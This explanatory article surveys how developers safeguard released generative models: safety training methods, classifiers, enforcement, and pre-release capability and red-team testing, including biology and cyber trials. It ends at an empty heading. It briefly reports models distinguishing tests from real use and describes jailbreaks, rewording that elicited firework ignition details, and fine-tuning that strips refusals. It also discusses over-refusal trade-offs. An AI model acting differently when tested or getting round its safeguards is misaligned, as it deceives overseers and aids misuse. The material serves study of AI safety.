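# Safeguards for released generative models: safety training, pre-release testing, risk disclosure and enforcement against misuse

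## What do developers mean when they say a model has safeguards?

A generative model is a computer program that produces text, images, audio or code on request, using patterns learned from a very large set of examples. ChatGPT and Claude are well-known products built on such models. A safeguard is any measure meant to stop people from using a released model to cause harm, such as writing malware or running a fraud. Companies usually announce several safeguards together, and the word covers very different things. Some change the model itself, while others are documents or rules for customers.

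Developers train a model in two stages, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review guided by more than 100 experts. In the first stage, pre-training, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples, many of them from the internet, through a network of simple processing units. An algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections between units, called weights, whenever the output is wrong. A text model learns to predict the next fragment of a document. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips or more. It produces a base model, which can continue almost any kind of document. Unless the developer has filtered the data, pre-training treats a recipe for poison the same way as a chemistry lesson.

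In the second stage, post-training, the developer trains the base model further on chosen examples, and rewards outputs that people rate highly while penalising the rest. This turns a text predictor into an assistant. Developers also teach the model to refuse requests at this stage. Post-training does not erase what the model learned earlier. OpenAI warned in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that further training can change a model's behaviour while the abilities of the pre-trained model, including the potential to generate harmful content, "remain latent".

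Most people use a finished model through an app run by its developer. Other companies build products that send requests to the model through a developer interface (an API), and some buy that access through a cloud provider or reseller. Some developers also publish the weights for download, so that anyone can run or alter the model on their own machines. Except when they download the weights, customers are using a system, meaning the model plus whatever software the developer has put around it. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. Many safeguards are part of the system rather than the model, so downloaded weights come without them.

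Safeguards against misuse also differ in purpose from safeguards against malfunction. In misuse, the model works well but the user has a harmful aim, as when a fraudster asks for a convincing email and gets one. In a malfunction, the model itself goes wrong, for example by inventing a medical fact or, in the extreme case, by operating outside anyone's control, and the user may be blameless. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, an update on technical safeguards, treat preventing misuse and preventing malfunction as two related goals. The goals overlap in places. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use, and if a model performs differently under test, a dangerous ability can go unnoticed until a customer finds it.

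### The parts of the package

Safeguards against misuse usually consist of safety training, pre-release testing, public risk disclosure and enforcement. Live screening of requests and answers comes between training and enforcement. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) is a useful guide because it covers one developer's whole process, from writing the rules to closing accounts.

Safety training, also called safety fine-tuning, is further training of a finished base model so that it declines harmful requests or handles them safely. It supports the claim that the model tends to refuse harmful requests, but this tendency is weaker in cases unlike those the training covered. In some studies, for example, chatbots took harmful actions more often when people used a language that appears rarely in the training data.

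Live screening relies mainly on classifiers, which are separate and usually smaller models that check requests or answers and can block them. Anthropic runs several at once, each for one type of harm. Developers who cite this safeguard are claiming that the system will stop some of what the model would have answered. Screening also avoids a problem with safety training, since a refusal trained into a model can affect every use of it. OpenAI gave the example of the sentence "I will kill you", which is unacceptable from a chatbot for children but may be fine in a story.

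In pre-release testing, developers measure what a model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold up. This includes red teaming, in which people or programs try to make the system fail as an attacker would. Testing supports a developer's claim to know how dangerous the model is and how far its safeguards can be trusted. These are measured separately because a model may be able to help with a weapon but still refuse to do so. Developers can also use the results to improve safeguards before release. When Anthropic tested a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, it concluded that the tool could increase the production of spam, so before launch it built new detection methods and a way to switch the tool off for suspicious accounts.

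Developers usually disclose a model's risks in a system card, a document they publish with the model that reports its tests, risks and safeguards. The card supports the claim that outsiders can see what the developer found, although the developer writes it and reading it can take some effort. The card for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, ran to 319 pages by Zvi Mowshowitz's count in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

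Enforcement starts with a usage policy, the developer's rules on what customers may not do. The developer looks for breaches and responds with a warning, a suspension, a ban or a report to the authorities. Developers who cite enforcement as a safeguard are claiming that people who misuse the model lose access to it.

Only training, screening and enforcement directly hinder a criminal. Testing and disclosure provide evidence about the other three, and they affect safety through the decisions they inform. A company could truthfully say that it had tested a model thoroughly and published everything, even if the results were terrible.

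When developers say a model has safeguards, they are often describing a particular release rather than the model itself. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two configurations of one model. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has additional safeguards that prevent certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has a different level of safeguards.

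### Two requests

Suppose that two people ask a chat app for a program that checks a list of servers for a known flaw and logs in wherever it finds one. One is a criminal who plans to lock a hospital's files and demand a ransom. The other runs that hospital's network and wants to find the flaw before somebody else does. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids the criminal's use and permits the administrator's, because it bans discovering or exploiting a system's weaknesses only where the owner has not authorised the work. Whether the use is allowed therefore depends on the owner's authorisation, which may not be mentioned in the request.

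The developer trains and tests the model before either person types a word, without any information about them. Anthropic tests with clear violations of its policy, ambiguous cases and long conversations, so its testers may well have tried something close to this request. They measure the share of such cases that the model handles properly. A reader of the system card can learn rates of this kind, but disclosure plays no further part in either conversation.

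A classifier may be the first thing to act on a request, with little but the text to go on. *Behold Mythos!* (2026), an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that classifiers in Claude Fable 5 check each prompt and flag those that touch on hacking, biology, chemistry and a few other subjects. A flag need not mean a refusal, since an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, takes over the high-risk queries, according to ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class AI model* (2026). Anthropic's 2025 account also described a gentler option, in which the system adds instructions to the text that guides the model to steer the answer away from, say, working malware.

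Such a classifier would plausibly flag a request to break into servers, whoever sent it. When the administrator sends it, this is a false positive, a harmless request that a safeguard blocks or refuses. How often false positives occur depends on how broad a range of requests the developer sets the classifier to flag. Mowshowitz found the range for biology "sometimes comically" broad, with all sorts of questions going to the weaker model.

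If the request gets through, the model's safety training affects how it responds. The model relies on the conversation, so it will probably refuse if the criminal mentions the ransom. A careful criminal will leave that out, and the two users' messages may then be identical. Training can't enable a model to distinguish between users who send identical text. An output filter can check the answer before it is sent, which helps to separate a general explanation from a working tool, but it can't distinguish between the users either.

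Enforcement can use more information because it can consider an account's activity over time. The hospital's network administrator goes on to ask how to patch the flaw, while the attacker asks for a program that encrypts files and later for help with a threatening letter. Anthropic uses a technique it calls hierarchical summarization, which summarizes individual interactions and then examines the summaries together to catch conduct that looks like a violation only in aggregate. It also compares account activity with typical patterns and with outside reports of attacks. This is the first point at which the two users look different to the developer, and by then the attacker may already have the first program. Reviewing past activity also requires records, and users of Claude Fable 5 had to accept that their data would be kept for 30 days.

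The administrator can supply the missing fact by applying to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which can give vetted users adjusted safeguards. Anthropic invites blocked users to apply and states that running into a block is not in itself a breach of its policy.

All of this assumes that both people use the developer's own app. If they use another company's product built on the developer interface, the developer may not know which end user sent what. On a help page for those companies, Anthropic lets them choose whether to pass on user identifiers, asks them to scramble any they send, and advises them to warn or suspend repeat offenders themselves. If the criminal has downloaded an open-weight model, the developer has no account to close, and the criminal can leave out any classifier. The only safeguard left is the model's safety training, which further training can remove.

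### Why developers stack imperfect measures

Each part fails somewhere in the hospital example, and developers do not really dispute this. Their answer is defence in depth, which means using several imperfect safeguards so that one catches what another misses. Bengio and colleagues describe a system that combines a safety-trained model with input and output filters and content monitors. In their 2025 update, they drew the idea as slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes. The slices are training, measures applied in the product, monitoring after release, and society's ability to resist and recover from harm.

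The hospital case suggests why combining several layers of safeguards could work better than strengthening any one of them. The layers use different information, since a classifier checks a message while an investigator can review weeks of activity. The case also suggests a weakness, because the classifier and the model both depend on the wording of a request, and a well-disguised one may get past both. The protection from combining layers therefore depends on how often they fail on the same misuse. There is little evidence on this from real use. Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence on how well safeguards work across diverse real-world uses as limited, and note that developers vary widely in how much they share.

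### How the package became standard

The release of GPT-4 in March 2023 was an early template. OpenAI published a technical report with a system card, which included nearly everything described above in some form. Before release, more than 50 outside experts in fields such as cybersecurity and biological risk attacked the model to find weaknesses. OpenAI also trained it to refuse harmful requests and to stop refusing harmless ones. An early version answered "How can I create a bomb?" with a general overview but would not say where to find cheap cigarettes. The later version refused the bomb question and answered the one about cigarettes, with a short warning about smoking. By OpenAI's own measure, GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than its predecessor, GPT-3.5.

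The card also described a usage policy, classifiers and human reviewers to detect breaches, and warnings, suspensions and bans for repeat offenders. OpenAI acknowledged that jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, still worked, and it included examples. For that reason, it urged other developers to adopt layers of protection. It withheld the model's size, its training data and the computing power behind it, citing competition and safety.

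Governments then turned parts of this practice into pledges. In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) accepted the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). They promised to have their systems tested before release, partly by independent experts; to give outsiders a way to report vulnerabilities; and to report publicly on what the systems could do and where people should not use them. A fuller version, *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), which the White House published that September, called for a report on every significant new public release within its scope, including the safety evaluations conducted.

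The July fact sheet contains eight commitments, but they don't include training models to refuse or policing customers. The pledges mainly covered safeguards that produce evidence and largely left out those that stop people from misusing models. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), published in October ahead of a summit at Bletchley Park, partly filled the gap. It listed nine processes. Many leading companies had already committed to six of them in July, and the additions included preventing and monitoring misuse.

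The last of these early pledges, the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), came in May 2024. In it, 16 organisations repeated the promises on red teaming and public reporting, and each also promised to publish a safety framework. This is a policy that sets in advance the thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable and explains how the company will stay below them. The companies also pledged not to develop or release a model if no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, which on paper tied testing to the decision to develop or release.

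For some signatories, the pledge mostly described what they already did. OpenAI pointed out at the time that it had adopted such a framework the year before. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. All the pledges of 2023 and 2024 were voluntary, but a few jurisdictions have since written similar duties into law. In 2026, OpenAI published a separate governance framework for specific regulatory obligations.

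## How is a model trained to refuse harmful requests?

Developers teach a model to refuse with much the same methods they use to teach it to be helpful. A base model might follow a question about poison with a recipe or with more questions of the same kind, and safety training makes a refusal much more likely. In the standard method, developers train the model on example answers, then train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, and finally train the original model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Most later methods keep this outline but change who or what judges the answers.

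### From example answers to a reward

People first write good answers to a set of prompts, or pick good ones from the model's own attempts. For a harmful prompt, a good answer might be a short refusal. The developer then trains the base model to predict these answers piece by piece, as in pre-training but on far less and more carefully chosen text. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, teaches the model to respond like an assistant. But good answers take a long time to write, and training on them doesn't teach the model which of two mediocre answers is worse.

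Comparing answers is easier than writing them. The developer therefore has the model produce several answers to each prompt and asks people which they prefer. It uses their choices to fit a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward. If answers A and B have rewards rA and rB, the usual assumption is:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

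If answer A has a reward of 2.0 and answer B has a reward of 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and the formula gives a probability of about 82% that people choose A. Only the difference matters, so rewards of 12.0 and 10.5 give the same result, and equal rewards give 50%. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the actual choice. Here the loss is 0.20 if people chose A and 1.70 if they chose B, so a choice given a low probability leads to a larger correction. After many comparisons, the reward model can score answers that no person has seen.

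Next comes reinforcement learning. The model answers a large number of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model only approximates human judgement, though, and if training pushes the score up without limit, the result is text that scores well and that people dislike. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. For a prompt x and an answer y, they maximise the average of:

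r(x, y) − β × log( p_new(y given x) / p_start(y given x) )

Here p_new is the probability that the model in training gives the answer, p_start is the probability before reinforcement learning began, and β sets the size of the penalty for drift. Suppose an answer earns a reward of 3.0, and the model now gives it half the time, up from once in 200 attempts. The ratio is 100 and its logarithm is about 4.6. With β at 0.1, the penalty is 0.46 and the net score is 2.54. An answer with a slightly lower reward could score higher if its probability had risen less.

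This objective has an exact best solution, which helps explain a criticism of safety training discussed below. Real training only approximates this solution, in which each answer's probability is its starting probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the starting model answers a dangerous question 90% of the time and refuses 10% of the time, and the reward is −2 for answering and +2 for refusing. With β at 0.5, the ideal model still answers about 0.3% of the time. The dangerous answer becomes rare, but no finite reward can reduce its probability to zero.

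*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) is the best-known early demonstration of this approach. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI used about 40 contractors to write and rank answers. People preferred the answers of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The safety gains were more modest, with the trained models producing about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful. Some developers have since used direct preference optimization, which trains the model directly on comparisons between answers, without a separate reward model.

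### Putting the rules in writing

Human feedback can be inconsistent, systematically flawed or incomplete, as Bengio and colleagues point out. With refusals in particular, raters who want to be safe tend to favour evasive answers, and a reward model fitted to their choices will score those answers higher. The raters' reasons also go unrecorded, so a developer that changes its policy may have to collect the comparisons again.

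*Constitutional AI* (2022), by Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, introduced a method of training a model with a short list of written principles. A model answered harmful prompts, criticised its own answers against a principle and rewrote them, and the researchers fine-tuned a model on the rewrites. In the comparison stage, a model chose the better of two answers according to a principle, and these choices replaced human labels on harmfulness. People still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness. In tests, crowd workers judged the resulting model less harmful than models trained on human harmlessness labels. It was also less evasive, since it tended to explain its objections. The method replaced thousands of separate human judgements about harm with a page of principles that anyone can read, but the outcome depends on how well a model applies them.

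In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI sought finer control by breaking the desired behaviour into small statements that a model can check, such as whether an answer contains an apology or a judgemental remark. They weighted the results and used them as an extra reward during reinforcement learning. If refusals sound preachy, the developer can change a rule and rerun the training without hiring raters again. The method scored 97.1 on a combined measure of avoiding unsafe answers and needless refusals, compared with 91.7 for a baseline trained on human feedback.

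In both methods the model learns the rules from examples and rewards, and never has to use the policy itself when it answers a customer. Guan, Joglekar and colleagues tried to change this in *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), for OpenAI's reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how the training data was produced. The developer attaches the relevant policy to a prompt, tells a model to consult it, and records both the reasoning and the answer. A second model with access to the policy discards unsafe examples. The developer then removes the policy from the prompt and trains on the remaining examples, so that the model learns to recall the rules unaided. Reinforcement learning follows. Guan and colleagues found that OpenAI's o1 resisted jailbreaks better than the earlier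 GPT-4o and also refused fewer harmless requests, whereas most earlier gains on one of these measures had made the other somewhat worse.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

All of these methods could still leave a model with only two choices, to comply or to refuse, and the choice depended on how the request sounded. Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI asked o3, a company model trained to refuse, for the electrical details of igniting a firework material from a distance. The model gave full specifications when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused when they reworded it to sound a little more suspicious, although the information requested was the same.

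An alternative method, safe completion, scores the content of the answer. One reward model rates safety from 0 to 1, another rates helpfulness on the same scale, and the final reward is the product of the two scores. In a hypothetical example, a complete answer to a dangerous question might score 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A bare refusal is safe but almost useless, so its reward might be 0.1. An answer that explains the general principles, leaves out the working details and suggests a legitimate alternative might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.6. Training therefore favors the most helpful answer that stays within the rules.

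OpenAI had to rewrite its policy to match. The old rule for wrongdoing depended on whether the user was asking for advice or instructions, while the new one depends on whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to harm. The model can answer a question about how car thieves operate with a broad overview of well-known methods. If a user states an intention to hurt someone, the model should refuse to give even general information that it would otherwise provide.

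To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which used safe completions. The prompts were about 9,000 safety-related requests from real ChatGPT use. In the matched pair, safe completion improved safety on ambiguous requests and kept it about level on plainly malicious ones, with a small decline on malicious requests about illegal activity. GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on ambiguous requests and 10 on malicious ones. Outside reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour:

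| Comparison | Answers judged safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Matched pair, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Matched pair, safe completion | 90% | 53% |
| o3 (refusal training) | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking (safe completion) | 90% | 56% |

The remaining failures were also less severe. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

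The matched pair is better evidence than the comparison between GPT-5 and o3, which differ in many other ways, but its safety gain is small. Part of the helpfulness gain also comes from the scoring, at least where a model did the grading, because the rubric it used gave a flat refusal the lowest mark by definition. A sample of everyday traffic also can't show how well the method resists a determined attacker. There is a case for keeping a firm refusal but making it more informative. *ALTSTEER* (2026) does this by steering the model while it is running.

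### What developers train towards in 2026

Anthropic still uses post-training to make its models behave in line with the values in a written constitution, according to its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It also pays crowd workers to choose between answers, evaluate safety and attack its models. The card describes the training process in less than a page and doesn't specify how much each kind of feedback contributes.

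OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* explained that, under an earlier version, a model should never give detailed instructions for building a bomb but should be willing to discuss politically or culturally sensitive questions. On 29 October 2026, the company reorganised the document around five values. The model should be faithful to what people intend, minimise harm, be honest and open, support people's ability to choose for themselves, and take care over those its work affects. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that OpenAI made the change because models now take more consequential actions and need good judgement in situations that their instructions don't cover.

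The value in OpenAI's Model Spec that applies to refusals is harm minimization, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of an action. The Spec also has a chain of command, in which OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) defends this arrangement by arguing that if OpenAI trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society, it would be ruling on morality at a very broad level. A refusal should therefore come from a rule or an instruction, not from the model's own view of the public good alone.

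Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the revised Model Spec with the earlier version and found the absolute prohibitions unchanged and the chain of command largely unchanged. He also found that the explanation of the highest-level rules now puts less emphasis on physical harm and more on exposing private information and breaking the law, a shift he thought was a mistake. The revision also forbids the model from getting around a restriction by delegating the work.

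His main complaint was that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show a reader or a model what to do when the values conflict. That could matter a good deal for refusals, where the difficulty is in requests like the hospital administrator's rather than the one about the bomb. He also contrasted the Spec's rules of action with Claude's constitution, which puts more weight on character.

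The Spec sets a target but doesn't measure how often models meet it. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI acknowledges its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document. The company is exploring new training methods to teach the values and has promised to share the results. Other developers have begun to publish similar documents, but Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, found little independent guidance on how to write one.

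### Measuring two kinds of error

A model that refuses everything never gives a harmful answer, so developers measure both how often a model refuses harmful requests or otherwise handles them safely, and how often it refuses harmless ones. They often call refusing a harmless request over-refusal. The harmless test requests have to include some that sound dangerous, such as a question about killing a process on a computer, or the test is too easy.

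Because most requests are harmless, small changes in the false-positive rate affect many people. In a hypothetical set of a million requests, 1,000 are harmful. A model that refuses 95% of the harmful requests and 0.5% of the rest lets 50 harmful requests through and refuses about 5,000 harmless ones. If stricter training raises those rates to 99% and 2%, only 10 harmful requests get through, but the model refuses about 20,000 harmless ones. Whether stopping 40 more harmful requests is worth 15,000 more needless refusals depends on what the 40 requests were for. It may well be worth it if they were for help with a biological weapon, but probably not if they were for crude jokes.

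The September 2026 card reports Anthropic's standard safety tests on Mythos 5.1, the version with looser safeguards. The model rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but it gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did. In a separate automated audit, it was more willing than Claude Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it could not verify. This helps an administrator who truthfully says that she owns the servers, but it also helps a criminal who falsely claims to own them.

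Training can sometimes improve one rate without worsening the other. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model kept a high rate of harmless responses to harmful requests while its over-refusal was among the lowest of any recent model. So answering more harmless questions probably didn't make Mythos 5.1's weaker result unavoidable, though the two cards don't establish what caused the difference.

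Test results also depend on the system prompt, the instructions that the developer or customer places before the conversation. On Anthropic's app, safety instructions in the system prompt improved how both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests. Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had got worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and Anthropic dealt with much of this by updating the app's system prompt. Updating the prompt is quicker than retraining but doesn't change the model, so a business that uses the same model through the developer interface without those instructions may get less safe behaviour than the app's results suggest.

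### What the training leaves in place

The main criticism of safety training is that it changes which answers a model tends to give but leaves its knowledge largely intact. The training objective gives some reason to expect this, because it rewards shifting probability from one answer to another and penalizes changing the model more than necessary. It includes no reward for removing knowledge.

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi, Panda and colleagues found direct evidence that much of the apparent safety of safety-trained models comes from how their answers begin. They compared safety-trained open-weight models with the base models they were built from, and measured how far the predictions differed at each point of an answer to a harmful request. Most of the difference lay in the first few tokens, the word fragments in which a model writes. Further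 into the answer, the trained models behaved much like the base models. When the researchers gave base models the opening words of a refusal, the models went on to refuse fairly reliably, even without safety training.

This helps explain why quite different jailbreaks work, since a model is less likely to refuse once something gets it past its usual opening. The experiments used fairly small models from before 2025, so they don't establish how shallow the training of a 2026 model is. They did show that shallowness depends partly on the training data. When the researchers added examples in which an answer starts out harmful and then turns into a refusal, the training also affected later parts of the answer, and the models withstood several common attacks better.

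Later fine-tuning can also weaken safety training. Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported that a small amount of harmful data could undo much of a model's refusal behaviour, and that harmless data also weakened it, though less (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, 2023). A business that fine-tunes a model on its own documents could therefore make it less safe without meaning to. Bengio and colleagues describe research in which models trained to write insecure code then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects. They also report that people have fine-tuned many open-weight models specifically to disable safeguards or carry out harmful tasks.

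Developers acknowledge many of the weaknesses of refusal training. OpenAI did so in its 2023 report on GPT-4, and Yuan and colleagues call refusal training brittle. Developers have tried other training methods in response. Deliberative alignment has the model reason about the safety policy before it answers, and safe completion penalises harmful content anywhere in the answer. Both plausibly reduce how much the first few words of an answer determine the rest, but the main safe-completion experiments did not measure this. Adversarial training, in which developers invent attacks and train the model to resist them, helps against the attacks they thought of, but Bengio and colleagues report that attackers routinely devise new ones.

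Defences against fine-tuning that weakens a model's refusals depend on who holds the weights. When OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to customer fine-tuning in August 2023, it announced that it would screen customers' training data. Screening can catch harmful examples, but it does less to prevent the gradual loss of refusals that comes from harmless ones, which a developer can find only by testing the model again after fine-tuning. Once the weights are public, the developer can neither screen the data nor retest the model. Researchers have tried to make models unlearn dangerous knowledge before release, but according to Bengio and colleagues, fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse this. Some evidence favours removing dangerous material from the data before pre-training, which leaves less for a later user to recover.

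## What is tested before release, who does the testing, and what can a test show?

Safety training leaves most of a model's knowledge in place, so developers must test separately what a model can do and what it will do. A capability test measures what the model could do for someone who got past its refusals, and testers usually run it with the safeguards off. A behaviour test measures how the finished model responds to ordinary customers and to people who ask for harmful things. A robustness test measures how hard it is to deliberately break the safeguards. All three are called safety testing, but a good result on one is weak evidence about the others.

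The term "red teaming" is confusing because people use it for two different jobs. In a capability test, a virologist, for example, uses a version of the model that rarely refuses, to find out how much it would help someone build a weapon. A hacker doing a robustness test works on the model with all its refusals and filters in place and tries to get past them.

### From question sets to bug bounties

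The easiest capability test to run is a set of questions with known answers. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, includes questions about images. Human experts averaged 0.221 on it, and Anthropic reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview scored 0.574. Developers can repeat a question set with every new model, but it measures knowledge rather than the ability to finish a project. They also learn little more from the test once a model scores more than twice as high as experts.

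In an agent task, the model gets tools and a goal and must complete many steps. To test hacking, testers build a simulated network called a cyber range. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, has a range called The Last Ones, where an attacker needs 32 steps to go from scouting a company's network to controlling all of it. The institute estimated that this would take a person about 20 hours. According to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. A month after the launch, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, as Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. Such a result applies to one version of a model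 and can go out of date quickly.

Agent tasks are harder to score than quizzes. On one long virology task, Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.77, slightly below Mythos Preview's 0.81. Anthropic traced the drop to shorter answers that skipped small steps worth points in the marking scheme, and didn't count it as a real loss of ability.

A model can know a lot and still be of little use, for instance because the user can't tell its good advice from its bad. Human uplift trials test for this by giving one group of people the model and another only the internet, then comparing how well they do the same task. Such trials are slow, and few companies ran them at first. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), part of its comparison of AI companies' safety practices, credited only one of seven companies, Anthropic, with running one. In Anthropic's trial, groups of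 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

Red teaming lets experts follow their own ideas more freely, so it can find problems that nobody thought to put in a question set. Its results also depend heavily on the expert. When chemists red-teamed Claude Mythos 5.1, two rated its help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, and a third gave it 0 on a scale from 0 to 4. In a bug bounty, the developer pays outsiders who report a working attack, so more people search for weaknesses in the safeguards. Anthropic used one for Claude Fable 5.

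### Getting the most out of a model

Elicitation is testers' effort to draw out the most a model can do. Without it, a low score may only mean that the model refused, lacked a tool or got a confusing prompt. When testing Mythos Preview, Anthropic used a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training that makes a model refuse. Anthropic gave the model search and research tools, let it reason at length before answering, studied its failures and rewrote the prompts to address them. For automated tests, Anthropic reported the highest score any version reached.

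Each of these steps can go wrong. Faulty tool calls slightly lowered Claude Opus 4.8's scores on some biology tests, and Anthropic discovered this only after publishing the scores. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5 still showed some tendency to refuse or hold back on a small fraction of biology tasks. In September 2026, Anthropic suspected that some of Mythos 5.1's scientific weaknesses were more pronounced in the helpful-only version. Anthropic's red teamers had used that version, so they may have underestimated the model that customers were about to get. Anthropic still considered the results relevant but was modestly less confident in them.

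Trials with people take so long that Anthropic runs them on an earlier snapshot of the model. For Mythos Preview, it used automated tests to check that the snapshot had comparable abilities. For Mythos 5, it made no direct comparison but expected the two versions to be broadly similar.

Even careful elicitation gives only a lower limit on what a model can do. Participants in these trials typically have 16 hours, while a determined group could spend months learning how to get good work out of the same model. But Anthropic points out that most would-be attackers will be worse at this than its testers, and argues that high test scores may overstate what people achieve in ordinary use.

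### A trial with a virus protocol

Anthropic's biology tests on Mythos Preview show how a developer puts such evidence together. The tests concerned two capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability defined in the company's safety framework. A model at the lower threshold could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known weapon. A model at the higher threshold could help a team backed by experts produce a new weapon far more damaging than COVID-19.

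One trial tested whether the model could help people turn published science into a complete plan. Biologists with PhDs, none of them specialists in weapons or defence, had 16 hours over three days to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders marked each protocol out of 96 and checked it for 18 critical failures, any of which would make the procedure fail. Anthropic said it would consider the result notable if people with the model averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures.

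Six people had only the internet, ten had the older Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve had a helpful-only Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview also did the task as an agent in five runs, with a wider set of tools. Protocols averaged 4.3 critical failures for people with Mythos Preview, 6.6 for people with Opus 4.6, and 4.0 for the agent runs. Anthropic also reported that people with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than the internet-only group. According to *Section 2*, an online guide to the system card, the internet-only group's average score was 0.27, compared with 0.68 for the agent runs. The best protocols from the Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 groups each had two critical failures, and nobody produced a complete protocol.

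The model helped a good deal, but nobody produced a procedure that would have worked as written. The groups were small, so small differences between them may not mean much. In an earlier trial, people with Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures, fewer than the later group had with the newer Opus 4.6. The earlier group had four days instead of three, which might explain the difference. The agent runs are in some ways the most worrying part of the trial, since they suggest that the biologists added little to what the model could write by itself. These results cover only written protocols, though, and Anthropic stressed that even with a perfect protocol the laboratory work remains difficult for experts.

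Other tests gave stronger signs of danger. Mythos Preview scored 0.81 and 0.94 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable. More than a dozen experts red-teamed the model and rated its help from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, meaning the model gave specific information that saves an expert meaningful time, and no expert gave a 4. In a separate trial, ten biologists tried to plan a biological catastrophe with the model's help, and expert graders found technical gaps in even the best plans.

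Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview fell short of the higher threshold. It found it hard to be confident about the lower one, so it applied that threshold's protections. That seems a sensible response to mixed evidence, but it means the virus trial, which the model did not "pass" by Anthropic's own standard, had little effect on the outcome. Anthropic acknowledged that its overall assessment involved judgement calls, because the model had already reached the top of many of the company's most objective tests.

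The judgement became harder with later models. In June 2026, Anthropic paired each of six biologists with an expert in using AI models, gave every team Claude Mythos 5, and asked them to design a way to protect rice from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Two of the three teams with general biologists beat all three teams with plant-disease specialists, and Anthropic called this the strongest single sign that the model was near the higher threshold. In September, it repeated the exercise with five teams and Mythos 5.1. The specialists scored slightly higher, though the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans were theirs. With so few teams, one good or bad plan can change the ranking. Nobody did the task without a model, so the graders had to estimate how long it would otherwise have taken. Their estimates for the June plans, which took 16 hours, ranged from 40 to 95 working days.

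### Who does the testing, and on what terms

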